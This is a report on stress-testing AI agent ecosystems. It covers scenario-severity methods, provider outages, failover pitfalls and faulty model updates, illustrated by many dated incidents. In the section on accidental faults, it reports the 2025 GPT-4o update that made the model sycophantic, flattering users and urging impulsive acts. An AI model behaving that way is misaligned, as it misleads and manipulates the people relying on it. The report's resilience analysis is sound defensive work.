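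A regulator of agents could write a much simpler rule, under which the provider with the largest share fails completely for one and a half times its longest outage of the past five years, or for eight hours if that is longer. If the longest outage was ten hours, the scenario would last 15 hours. If it was four hours, the calculation would give six, so the eight-hour minimum would apply. Without the minimum, a few years with only short outages might produce a mild test just as deployers were coming to rely on the provider most. Even with it, deployers might buy only eight hours of backup cover.

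### Statistical distance

Large moves in two variables may each be plausible while their combination is not. Suppose provider A tracks demand for its model and the model's response time, which usually rise together. A day with very high demand and very long delays would be bad but unsurprising, whereas very high demand with unusually short delays would be strange.

Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is, taking into account the way variables normally move together. Express each variable in standard deviations from its average, so that 2 means two standard deviations above normal. Call them x and y, and their correlation ρ. The distance D is then given by

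D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

If demand and delays have a correlation of 0.6, high demand with long delays (2, 2) gives D² = (4 − 4.8 + 4) / 0.64 = 5, a distance of 2.24. High demand with short delays (2, −2) gives D² = (4 + 4.8 + 4) / 0.64 = 20, a distance of 4.47. Each variable moves by two standard deviations in both cases, but the second combination is twice as far from normal conditions. If the variables followed a normal distribution, about 8% of days would be at least as unusual as (2, 2), compared with about one day in 22,000 for (2, −2).

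Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, used this distance to search for the worst plausible case. The regulator first sets a maximum distance, which defines an elliptical region of plausible combinations. It then specifies how much loss each combination would cause and searches the region for the combination with the largest loss.

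Suppose the loss is x + y and the maximum distance is 2.24. The worst case is then (2, 2), with a loss of 4. If demand does three times as much harm as delay, the loss becomes 3x + y and the worst case moves to about (2.18, 1.70), with a loss of 8.2, compared with 8.0 at (2, 2). The search finds the worst combination without anyone having to guess it, which helps protect the regulator from the charge that it tested one bad combination and overlooked a worse one.

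Breuer and colleagues also dealt with scenarios that fix only some of the variables. If a regulator sets demand at 2 and leaves out delay, it implicitly holds delay at its average, which gives a distance of 2.5. Setting delay at its expected value given that demand, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, is more plausible because the distance is then only 2. The Federal Reserve applies the same idea when it uses a model to fit output and inflation to its path for unemployment.

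A second difficulty is that the size of the region can depend on the number of variables. If a regulator chooses the region that contains 95% of outcomes, it extends to a distance of 2.45 for two normally distributed variables and 4.28 for ten. Adding eight variables that have no effect on losses would therefore make the worst case worse. Breuer and colleagues avoided this by fixing the distance instead of the percentage.

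French authorities have used a statistical standard in practice, though it is a probability and not necessarily a Mahalanobis distance. The Banque de France and Bank of England explain that the scenario in their current system-wide exercise has a severity of 1 in 1,000 over ten business days. A year has about 25 such periods, so a shock of this size would occur about once in 40 years if the periods were independent. Financial markets have daily prices going back that far, but there is no comparable record for an AI model that has been on sale for a year.

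Statistical distance also relies on past correlations holding in a crisis, when they are most likely to change. It suits variables that rise and fall, such as demand, delay and price, but a provider's decision to withdraw a model has no useful standard deviation. For agents, the method will help most in checking that the numbers within a scenario are consistent with each other. The Federal Reserve checked its 2026 market shock in this way and revised two parts of it to make the shocks to similar exposures more consistent and plausible.

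### Reverse stress testing

A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the events that would cause it. British rules require banks and insurers to identify events that would make their business unviable, so managers must consider outcomes they might prefer to leave out of an ordinary test.

In the invented ecosystem, the regulator might define failure as 300 deployers being unable to serve their customers for more than a day. Losing provider C could not cause this alone, since only 200 deployers use it. Losing B would cause it only if none of the 300 deployers that use B had a working backup. Losing A would cause it if 60% of its 500 deployers lacked one. A failure of the cloud beneath A and C would cause it if only 43% of the 700 affected deployers lacked one.

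The regulator can now investigate how many of A's customers have tried running their agents on another model. It can also check whether any provider or cloud company has been down for more than a day and, if so, what kept it down. Most British financial firms' exit plans are still untested, so a failure rate of 60% among backups would be hard to rule out.

Reverse testing identifies scenarios that would cause failure and how severe they would have to be, but the regulator has to justify their plausibility in another way. If the ecosystem would fail only when five unrelated companies collapsed in the same hour, the test would be evidence that the ecosystem was robust. Reverse testing can also create false comfort, because people tend to stop looking once they have found one or two routes to failure.

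### Single points of failure

Sometimes the best evidence for a scenario is a map of who depends on what. If the map shows that 700 deployers cannot run without one cloud company, the regulator knows that all 700 would stop if the company's service did. The scenario is plausible even if the company has no failure on record, because any computer service can stop.

The Federal Reserve uses this reasoning in part of its stress test. Large banks with substantial trading or custody operations must estimate what they would lose if their largest counterparty (the firm on the other side of their trades) unexpectedly defaulted. Each bank's own exposures determine which counterparty that is. The Federal Reserve does not need to show that the firm is in trouble, and naming one that was might start a panic.

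A similar rule for agents would require each deployer to cope with losing the supplier it relies on most. This would suit a single-firm test. In a system-wide test, the regulator would remove the supplier that the most deployers share. That might be a small login service that isn't any deployer's most important supplier.

The argument can justify the choice of what fails but not how long the failure lasts, so the duration has to come from precedent or engineering evidence. It can also justify scenarios that are too extreme, such as the failure of the electricity grid or the government, because every deployer depends on those too. And an apparent single point of failure may not be one. A cloud company usually runs several regions, which are separate groups of data centres, so a fault that stops one may leave the others running. To defend a scenario in which the whole company stops, the regulator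 would have to find something that all the regions share, such as the system that checks customers' identities.

### Expert judgement and threat intelligence

When records are sparse and the map is incomplete, a regulator can ask people who know the systems. The British financial sector has done this for AI. Breeden told the Treasury Committee that the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which authorities and firms prepare together for disruption, has an AI taskforce. The taskforce published two "severe-but-plausible" cyber scenarios, in which attackers use new AI tools, for firms to use in their own tests.

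The regulator can make expert judgement easier to inspect by asking each expert separately, before they confer, and recording their reasons. Suppose five engineers estimate the longest outage that provider A might suffer at 6, 8, 12, 24 and 72 hours. The average is about 24 hours, but the regulator would learn more by asking why the last engineer said 72. Perhaps she knows that the model's stored files exist in only two places. The regulator can check this, and the estimate would then rest on how the system is built instead of on her opinion alone.

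Threat intelligence is information about real attackers, including their tools, aims and targets. It can support a scenario without precedent if it shows that someone has both the means and a motive to cause it. It goes out of date quickly, and the best of it is often secret, so deployers may have to trust the regulator's account of it. Attackers also choose when to attack, which affects the timing of some scenarios more than others.

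Experts who read the same reports and work for similar companies will tend to make the same mistakes. They may also benefit from a particular answer. A provider's engineers know the most about how it could fail, but the provider would rather not see a three-day outage in an official document. Firms that help write the scenarios for their own test have a similar reason to keep them mild. Expert judgement therefore works best for filling gaps left by the other grounds.

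### Assuming that the failure has happened

All these grounds help a regulator argue that an event could occur. Regulators concerned with operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep providing important services through disruption, instead assume the event happens and ask whether customers would still get what they need. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, tells them in *Principles for Operational Resilience* (2021) to assume that disruptions will occur. It defines a bank's tolerance for disruption as the level the bank is willing to accept "given a range of severe but plausible scenarios".

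The British regime is similar. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, sets out its expectations in *Operational resilience* (2021). A firm identifies its important business services and sets an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption it could allow before the harm became intolerable. It then maps the people, systems and suppliers behind each service and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby notes that the transitional period ended in 2025, so firms must now meet the standard in full, including for services that use AI.

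"Severe but plausible" means something different in a resilience test than in a capital test. In the Federal Reserve's capital test, the exact fall in house prices determines the size of the loss, so a small change in the scenario can cost a bank money. In a resilience test, the retailer either can or cannot pay refunds without its model, and the answer is often the same whether a flood, a failed update or a legal dispute made the model unavailable. The regulator can therefore spend less time defending the cause and more defending the duration, which determines whether the retailer's manual process will keep working.

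The cause still matters when it affects the remedies, for example when the backup runs on the cloud that failed. But the regulator does not have to tell participants everything it knows. The Bank of England's first system-wide exercise included the default of a mid-sized hedge fund, which explained part of the turmoil and influenced how banks behaved. The French authorities gave no cause, because they wanted to see how firms would react in what the Banque de France and Bank of England call a "fog of war". A deployer in a real outage would face similar uncertainty, since it would have to decide in the first ten minutes whether to switch models, when the provider itself might not know what had gone wrong.

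Shelby's main criticism of the resilience approach is that most tolerances measure time. They work for a service that stops, but an AI model can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse. In his example, a model that decides who gets credit becomes less and less accurate as the lender moves into a new group of customers. The firm never breaches its tolerance, because the service stays available throughout. Shelby argues from examples rather than measured incidents, but the gap follows from the definition of a time-based tolerance.

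A deployer could close the gap by setting a second tolerance, for errors. The retailer might decide that no customer should wait more than two days for a refund and that no more than 1 refund in 200 should be wrong. Suppose it pays 10,000 refunds a day and a change to the model raises the error rate from 0.2% to 3%. Wrong refunds would rise from 20 a day to 300, six times the limit of 50, with no downtime. The retailer would also have to check a sample of refunds by hand to know whether it had passed the limit.

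### Whether agents have enough history

The most serious objection to testing agents is that nobody can estimate how likely these events are. Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting their models to real data as the central open problem in their work. The record is also short. If failures that stop agents across the ecosystem had a probability of 8% a month, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. Three years without such a failure are therefore compatible with a risk of about one a year, and also with a risk of one a century.

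The record also becomes outdated as providers replace their models, deployers give agents new powers, and the connections between systems change. Data from the first of the three years may describe an ecosystem that no longer exists, so waiting for more data would not necessarily help. A critic might conclude that any scenario is arbitrary and that a regulator should not impose costs based on one.

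A stress test estimates what would happen if a given shock occurred, which doesn't require knowing the shock's probability. For example, a regulator could test whether hospitals would still be able to sort their urgent referrals if provider A were down for eight hours. The answer depends on staff, backups and spare capacity, which people can examine now, and it would be the same whether the outage had a probability of 1% or 20%. Similarly, a fire drill is useful even though nobody knows the probability of a fire in that particular building.

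This reply is convincing about the test itself, but it does not settle what to do with the results. Suppose the test shows that a backup would save a deployer £400,000 in an outage, and the backup costs £20,000 a year. The backup is worth buying if the chance of an outage is more than 5% a year. The regulator needs only a reason to think the chance is higher than that, not a precise estimate. If the backup cost £200,000 a year, the threshold would be 50%, and the regulator would need far better evidence. A plausible scenario can therefore justify a cheap precaution, but the regulator needs something closer to a probability to justify an expensive one.

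Asking what would happen if a shock occurred also doesn't remove the need for the shock to be plausible. A regulator could ask what would happen if every computer in the country stopped for a year, but no deployer should have to pay to prepare for such an implausible event.

### Four questions for each shock

The five common shocks in the following sections differ in how much evidence there is for them, and a ground that supports one may be of no use for another. Each section therefore asks the same four questions:

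1. What fails? The answer should name the lowest layer that the affected deployers share and explain how its failure reaches their agents.
2. What precedent exists? Incidents involving AI models count for most. Where an incident comes from another kind of system, the similarity needs an argument.
3. What levels should the regulator set? These are the seven choices in the table, each with its own reason.
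4. What is the best objection? A strong objection may show that the event is impossible as described, that the chosen level is too high, or that firms could do nothing about it anyway.

An objection to the severity level may not affect the rest of the scenario. If critics showed that provider A could always restore its service within a day, the regulator would have to drop a three-day outage but could still defend an eight-hour one.

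## Outage of a dominant model provider

In this scenario, provider A breaks down and the 500 deployers that use its model lose service at the same time. The cause is a fault in the provider's own systems or those of its suppliers, rather than a demand surge or legal order, which can also make a model unavailable. Providers publish accounts of many such failures, so there is a long public record of them.

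### How one fault stops a provider

A large provider runs many copies of each model on many computers, so it can lose some of them without much harm. It is more vulnerable to failures in the stages that every request passes through before reaching a model. A call from the retailer's agent first crosses the networks of outside companies. The provider then checks the key that identifies the retailer, looks up the account in a database, and routes the call to a computer with room for it. If one of these stages fails, calls fail even though the provider's models still work.

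On 21 November 2023, a database failure disrupted ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT*, maintenance knocked out both read replicas, which are copies of the database that answer lookups. The main database stayed up, but OpenAI's company-wide service for checking identities relied on the replicas. Failures peaked at 75% of ChatGPT requests, and the disruption lasted from 1:48 to 5:21 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers could not revive the replicas or start new ones in other regions, so they worked with their supplier to start two in the original region. The write-up gives no year, but Android Authority's *ChatGPT back up after hours long outage* (2023) reported the outage that day and quoted OpenAI's explanation about the replicas.

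That outage affected chatbot users more than agents. During the incident, OpenAI told customers that text-generation requests, which agents depend on, were working almost normally. In February 2023, OpenAI had likewise isolated its text-generation service from another database failure and kept it online while ChatGPT struggled. Recovery was slow that time, partly because the failure happened at night on a holiday weekend and the repair needed staff who were not on call. A regulator that sets its scenario on a holiday therefore has reason to assume a longer outage.

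A configuration change can cause an outage even when no hardware fails. On 25 July 2026, an update changed how OpenAI's systems routed requests, and an internal service could not handle the change (OpenAI, 2026). The service could no longer fetch user data, so logins and other functions failed across ChatGPT, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, which deployers' software uses to call the models. Eleven days earlier, another routing change had sent too much web traffic to a small part of the company's capacity, and OpenAI took 40 minutes to notice and reverse it (OpenAI, 2026).

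The longest of these outages began late on 9 June 2025, when a routine operating system update restarted a network program on many of OpenAI's model servers and cut their connections. Error rates rose gradually. They were still near 5% two hours after the start, and later peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API. OpenAI needed more than 15 hours to restore everything, partly because it had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers quickly.

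Outages can also start with a model provider's supplier. On 23 July 2026, a maintenance system at one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers reached more network equipment than its operators intended and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of one region. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then switched on in other regions and dropped OpenAI's traffic. OpenAI did not recover fully until 2:26 p.m., nearly seven hours after the first errors (OpenAI, 2026). On 18 November 2025, a networking supplier's faulty configuration took down OpenAI's websites for about three hours but left the API working, so agents that called the models directly would have kept running (OpenAI, 2025).

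Safeguards and repairs also caused further trouble in other cases. On 25 July engineers undid the faulty update within an hour, but an automated system reinstalled it about 90 minutes later. On 4 March 2026 OpenAI disengaged a protective mechanism that had paused some scheduling work, and all the queued changes ran at once, removing model capacity for half an hour (OpenAI, 2026). A realistic scenario might therefore include a relapse, which would disrupt deployers that had just switched back from their backups.

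### The clouds beneath the providers

The Amazon Web Services outage of 19–20 October 2025 is a useful precedent for the failure of a shared cloud. Two automated processes in the company's Northern Virginia region interfered with each other and left the address record for a widely used database service blank. Amazon corrected the record in under three hours, but the systems that start new virtual computers had fallen behind, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Companies in many industries lost service even though their own software was not at fault.

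The British industry exercise in October rehearsed the loss of a global cloud provider, the same scenario as the 2026 CORST. The choice of scenario shows that people who run and supervise these systems think such an outage is worth preparing for. It is weaker evidence of how long an outage would last, because an exercise assumes the failure rather than estimating it.

### How often outages happen

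The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports four OpenAI incidents in the four days to 25 July and about 166 in nine months, or roughly 18 a month. These totals include small faults, so a regulator that used 18 a month as the frequency of provider outages would badly overstate it. One of the four incidents affected image generation and another affected a code review tool, neither of which the refund agent uses.

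Anthropic's status pages usually list the times and products affected but not the cause. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026) records an 82-minute incident on 6 May that affected the company's main products, including its API. In June, three incidents occurred within about 20 hours. The first lasted half an hour on 22 June, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). The second occurred early the next day, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The third and largest disrupted the chat service, the coding tools and the API that morning for about 85 minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026). Mint reported that the separate government service appeared to keep running.

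On 24 August, errors affected several of Anthropic's most capable models for 2 hours and 45 minutes, according to the company's notice, reproduced in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Outlook Business reported that requests failed for developers who used the API in their products.

| Date | Provider | Length | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2023 | OpenAI | 3 h 33 min | Database maintenance |
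| 9–10 June 2025 | OpenAI | 15 h 24 min | Operating system update |
| 23 June 2026 | Anthropic | About 1 h 25 min | None |
| 23 July 2026 | OpenAI | 6 h 42 min | Supplier's network maintenance |
| 25 July 2026 | OpenAI | 51 min, then 34 min | Configuration update |
| 24 August 2026 | Anthropic | 2 h 46 min | None |

Only two of these outages lasted more than four hours. An OpenAI login failure on 11 November 2026 may also count as a long outage. International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?* cites a monitoring site's estimate that it lasted about ten hours. But it affected logins, sign-ups and several ChatGPT features, so agents that authenticate with an API key may have kept working.

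Repeated faults matter as much as long ones. After the 2023 outage, OpenAI promised to keep spare database capacity ready during maintenance. On 19 July 2026, cloud maintenance again took out a database replica, this time behind an identity service, and the remaining copies could not handle the load. Automatic failover did not move enough traffic, so OpenAI redirected it by hand and restored service in 57 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). The company recovered faster than in 2023, but because a similar fault recurred, the 2023 outage cannot be dismissed as a problem it has since fixed.

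### What studies of incidents add

Public write-ups tend to cover large failures, so two studies of Microsoft's internal records give a better view of ordinary ones. One of them, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), analysed 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025. About 60% began in the software that runs the models, mostly because requests timed out or the machines ran short of resources. Infrastructure caused 20%, faulty model settings 16%, and operational problems such as misconfigured alerts 4%.

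Recovery could be slow. A quarter of the incidents took longer than about 32 hours to mitigate in April, and longer than about 49 hours in May. These figures are weak support for a scenario in which every customer loses service for two days, because 96% of the incidents affected a single endpoint, the address through which customers reach one particular model service. The sample also contains no incidents from the two most critical levels of Microsoft's severity scale, where the loss of a whole provider would presumably belong.

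*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. Infrastructure caused 27% of the serious incidents studied in depth, configuration 25%, code bugs 22%, incorrect use by customers 14% and operator errors 13%. AI incidents took 72% longer to mitigate than incidents in other cloud services, though the paper withholds the actual hours.

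People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38% of the AI incidents, compared with 14% of other incidents. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the services being new, with nearly half still in development or preview. The gap may have narrowed since, because monitors detected 74% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues examined a year or so later. A deployer will still sometimes notice a failure before its provider does, so a scenario could reasonably withhold official confirmation for the first half hour.

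Together, the studies and write-ups suggest that a regulator should worry more about failures in databases, routing systems and login services than in the software that runs a model. That software fails more often, but usually for one group of customers, while a failure in the other systems affects everyone.

### An agent in the middle of a task

An agent that loses access to its model partway through a task may already have done something it can't undo, whereas a chatbot's user sees an error and can ask again later. Suppose an agent needs 12 model calls to process a £30 refund and requests the payment in the ninth. If the model becomes unavailable just after that, the customer gets the money, but the retailer's records still show the refund as due and nobody has sent the confirmation email.

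The restart may then cause a second error, because software that begins the task again from the first call will pay another £30. The retailer can prevent this by giving each refund a unique reference, so that the payment service recognises and ignores a repeated request. This works only if the software reuses the reference after the restart and the payment service checks it. An agent that books a courier or emails a supplier may have no such protection.

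Partial outages can leave more of these half-finished tasks than total ones. Suppose the retailer's agents start 1,000 refunds an hour and each takes three minutes, so 50 are in progress at any time. A sudden total outage would prevent new refunds from starting and interrupt about a quarter of the 50, or 12 refunds, after payment but before completion. Suppose instead that 25% of calls fail, the peak rate for OpenAI's API in June 2025, and that the software stops a refund at the first failed call. If failures are independent, 7.5% of refunds get past the ninth call (0.75⁹) but only 3.2% get past the twelfth (0.75¹²). The difference, 4.3% or 43 refunds an hour, is the share that stops after payment. Over six hours, that would leave about 260 half-finished refunds.

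A deployer can limit the damage by pausing its agents when errors rise, but only if it notices the errors. Anthropic's August outage began at 9:50 p.m. Pacific time, and one user quoted by Outlook Business predicted that people who had left agents running overnight would find their work undone in the morning.

Agents can also lose state, the record of what they have done and what remains. If the provider stores that record, the deployer may be unable to continue the task with that provider or move it to another. International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* reported that Codex users had trouble starting and resuming tasks on 1 December 2026. After an outage on 3 September, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex remotely might have to pair their phones with it again. Even a small manual step like this would take a lot of staff time at a company with thousands of unattended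 agents.

Customers may keep waiting long after service returns. If the retailer's agents can handle 25% more than their normal load, a seven-hour outage leaves a backlog of 7,000 refunds. The agents can clear only 250 of these an hour while keeping up with new requests, so the backlog takes another 28 hours to clear. The retailer must also work out which of the interrupted refunds it has already paid. A stress test that ended when the model came back would miss most of this delay.

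### Three proposed levels

The following levels are proposals for a regulator to adjust. In each, the outage begins without warning at 9 a.m. on a working day and affects all 500 of provider A's customers, while providers B and C work normally.

| | Several hours | Full day | Several days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 7 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Depth | 75% of calls fail | 75% of calls fail | Every call fails |
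| Speed of onset | Five minutes | Two hours | Five minutes |
| Main ground | Precedent | Precedent, extended by a rule | Single point of failure and expert judgement |

The shortest level lasts seven hours, which is the length of OpenAI's outage of 23 July 2026 rounded up. Its depth, 75%, comes from the November 2023 outage. No single recorded outage combined the two, and the 75% applied to ChatGPT, not the API. The combination is still credible, because a failure of the service that checks deployers' keys would also stop API calls. The seven hours should include a brief recovery halfway through, as in July.

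Raising the failure rate above 75% would barely change how many tasks finish. At 75%, if the retailer's software tried each call up to four times and the attempts were independent, only about 1% of its 12-call refunds would go through. The regulator therefore has little reason to argue over whether 75% or 90% of calls should fail.

The regulator could justify the full-day length with the rule suggested earlier, one and a half times the longest outage of the past five years. OpenAI's outage of 15 hours and 24 minutes in June 2025 would give about 23 hours. Counting only the time until the API recovered, just under 13 hours, would give 19. The Amazon outage supports a similar length at the cloud layer. The slow onset also comes from June 2025, and it tests whether a deployer switches or waits at a 5% error rate, a decision that a sudden failure would not test. The depth goes well beyond that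 incident's 25%, so the regulator would have to justify it with an argument about the login service or the cloud as well as a precedent.

None of the outages described here lasted a full day. To justify the longest level, three days, the regulator would have to identify something that provider A could not replace quickly, such as a damaged data centre, account records that are corrupt in every copy, or systems that engineers must rebuild after an attack. It could then ask A's engineers how long the repair would take and what they had rehearsed. If A kept independent copies of its records and could run from several sites, it might show that three days was implausible, and the regulator should then drop this level. Until the regulator has evidence that a three-day outage is plausible, it should use this level only in exploratory exercises, not in tests with penalties.

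The regulator could also place the fault in the cloud beneath A and C, which would remove C as a backup.

### Whether backups answer the scenario

The best objection to this scenario, that sensible deployers keep a second provider, is not a reason to reject it. A deployer that can switch within minutes would lose little even if A stayed down for three days, and a test showing that nearly all deployers could switch would be a good result.

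The outages of 3 September 2026 also show that a second provider may be down at the same time. ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages that morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages were common but that it was unusual for all three to fail at once. OpenAI traced its first errors to a routing fault between 7:43 and 8:17 a.m. Pacific time, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Pulsetic records that Anthropic opened its incident at 6:26 and dated the end of the impact to 9:16. During the 34 minutes of OpenAI's routing fault, a deployer that used OpenAI with Claude as its backup would have switched from one failing service to another.

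Chance alone would rarely produce such an overlap. Suppose three providers each have one serious outage a month, lasting three hours and starting at a random time. A given pair would be down together about once in ten years, and all three about once in 1,600 years. If each provider had three such outages a month, all three providers would still be down together about once in 60 years. Outages do not start at random, though. If providers make more changes during the working day, when demand is also high, their failures will overlap more often than in this calculation, even without a shared cause.

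Part of the September episode may have had a shared cause. SpaceXAI blamed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to affected "compute partners". Mint had reported in June that Anthropic had an infrastructure agreement with SpaceX. Anthropic attributed its outage to an infrastructure problem, but Xinhua found no public confirmation that any of the outages were linked. A regulator should cite the day as proof that several providers can fail at the same time, but leave open whether it was a common shock.

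Using several providers did not protect everyone. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from more than one company, also had problems and attributed them to the failures at Claude and Grok, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. A product that offers several models may still need a specific one for a given task.

Failover may not start, even when the backup is healthy, if the provider's error messages are misleading. On 2 June 2026, a fault in a shared system made Codex reject requests as if users had exceeded their usage limits, OpenAI (2026) explains. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI down* reports that on 25 September users got messages saying their keys were incorrect. Software that responds to usage-limit errors by slowing down will wait and retry, and an engineer who sees the key error might replace a working key. In both cases, a rule such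 as "switch when the provider reports a server error" would not move the agent to the backup.

Deployers can fix much of this. They can keep their own record of each task, attach references to payments, and switch providers when too few tasks finish, whatever error message appears. They can also run a small share of live work on the backup every week to check whether its model handles their instructions and tools properly. A regulator should not give a deployer credit for a backup until it has seen that backup work. Even then, B or C might be overloaded if everyone switched at once.

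## A faulty or compromised model update

An update to provider A's model can make its answers worse without causing any calls to fail. The retailer's agent keeps working but approves refunds it should refuse, and the harm grows until somebody notices. The severity of the event therefore depends most on how long detection takes.

In the earlier example, the error rate on the retailer's 10,000 daily refunds rose from 0.2% to 3%, an extra 280 wrong refunds a day. That comes to about 12 if someone stops the fault after an hour and 8,400 if it takes 30 days. In an outage, the retailer would know within minutes that something was wrong.

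Backups help much less here. According to Trout and colleagues, most application developers keep a backup running with another provider, which protects against a flaw at one of them. But software usually switches to the backup when calls fail, and calls to a faulty or compromised model still succeed.

### How an update reaches an agent

The retailer's software calls a model by name. An automatic name points to whichever version the provider currently recommends, so the agent changes when the provider recommends a different version. A fixed name, which usually includes a date, points to the same version until the deployer chooses to switch. This lets the deployer test a new version first, but only for a while, because providers eventually retire old versions. A retailer that bought a finished customer-service product may not know which kind of name the product uses.

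Staying on a fixed model version keeps only the model itself unchanged. The provider can still change the software that routes each request, picks each word of the answer and sometimes adds standing instructions, without changing the model's name.

Providers often test an update internally, release it to a small group of users and then extend it to everyone. If something goes wrong, they can roll back to the earlier version. A rollback stops new errors but does not recover money that agents have already paid out.

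### Accidental faults in AI models

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

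OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The company later suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A refund agent with the same flaw would probably accept weak claims from insistent customers, who would have no reason to complain.

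OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the case shows how quickly a faulty update can reach a very large population. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the update was to ChatGPT, and a deployer that called a specific version of the model would have kept the old one.

The bugs that affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025 were harder to spot. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run the models. The first began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer documents. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code. The third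 sometimes stopped a model from considering the most likely next word.

The share of requests affected understates the effect on users. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes Anthropic's notice that the first bug had affected "a small percentage" of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If 0.8% of calls are bad and the bad calls are independent, 9% of the retailer's 12-call refunds will include at least one. If 16% are bad, 88% will. In reality the bad calls came in clusters, because after one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later requests tended to go there too, so some users were affected repeatedly while others were spared.

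Staying on a fixed model version would not have protected deployers, because all three bugs were in the systems around the models. Where a deployer bought the model mattered more. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two bugs did not affect either cloud. But Amazon's customers did not get the routing fix until 18 September, two weeks after Anthropic first deployed it.

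Users reported problems from early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, lists it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

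A similar episode followed in spring 2026. On 14 April, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that users were complaining about Claude's performance. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. These changes affected Claude Code and a toolkit for building agents, but not the API.

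In the first change, Anthropic cut the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays, then reversed the decision after users objected. The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug caused it to clear the reasoning at every later turn, so the agent kept working while losing the record of why it had chosen to act. The third was an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent's coding worse.

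Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and internal use by Anthropic staff all missed the bug in the second change. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code with the full context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Better models may therefore shorten detection times, at least for faults in code.

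| Fault | Began | Reversed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes sycophantic | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 days |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 30 days or more |
| Claude produces stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude drops likely words | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 9–18 days |
| Claude Code reasons less | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
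| Claude Code loses its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code keeps answers too short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

Five of these seven faults lasted more than a week, while the longest provider outage in the previous section lasted less than 16 hours. The sample exaggerates the difference because companies rarely publish long explanations of faults they catch within minutes.

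### The CrowdStrike update

The best-known faulty update involved ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective file to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and banks and hospitals lost the use of some systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand over the following days.

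CrowdStrike sent the file to everyone at once. Some customers had chosen to stay a version behind for safety, but that setting applied only to the main program, not to the data files it read. A deployer with a fixed model version is in much the same position, because the supplier can still change other parts of the system.

The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence of how far a faulty update can reach and how long repairs can take, but not of how quickly a fault would be noticed, because crashed computers are obvious. The worst accident for agents would spread as widely as CrowdStrike's update and last for weeks, as some of Anthropic's faults did, but none of these incidents did both.

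### Why wrong answers are hard to notice

Automatic monitors mostly check for failed requests. Of the 156 Microsoft incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, 74% produced the same general server error, and only about five involved invalid output from a badly configured model. Such faults may be rare, but monitors built around error codes would also tend to miss them.

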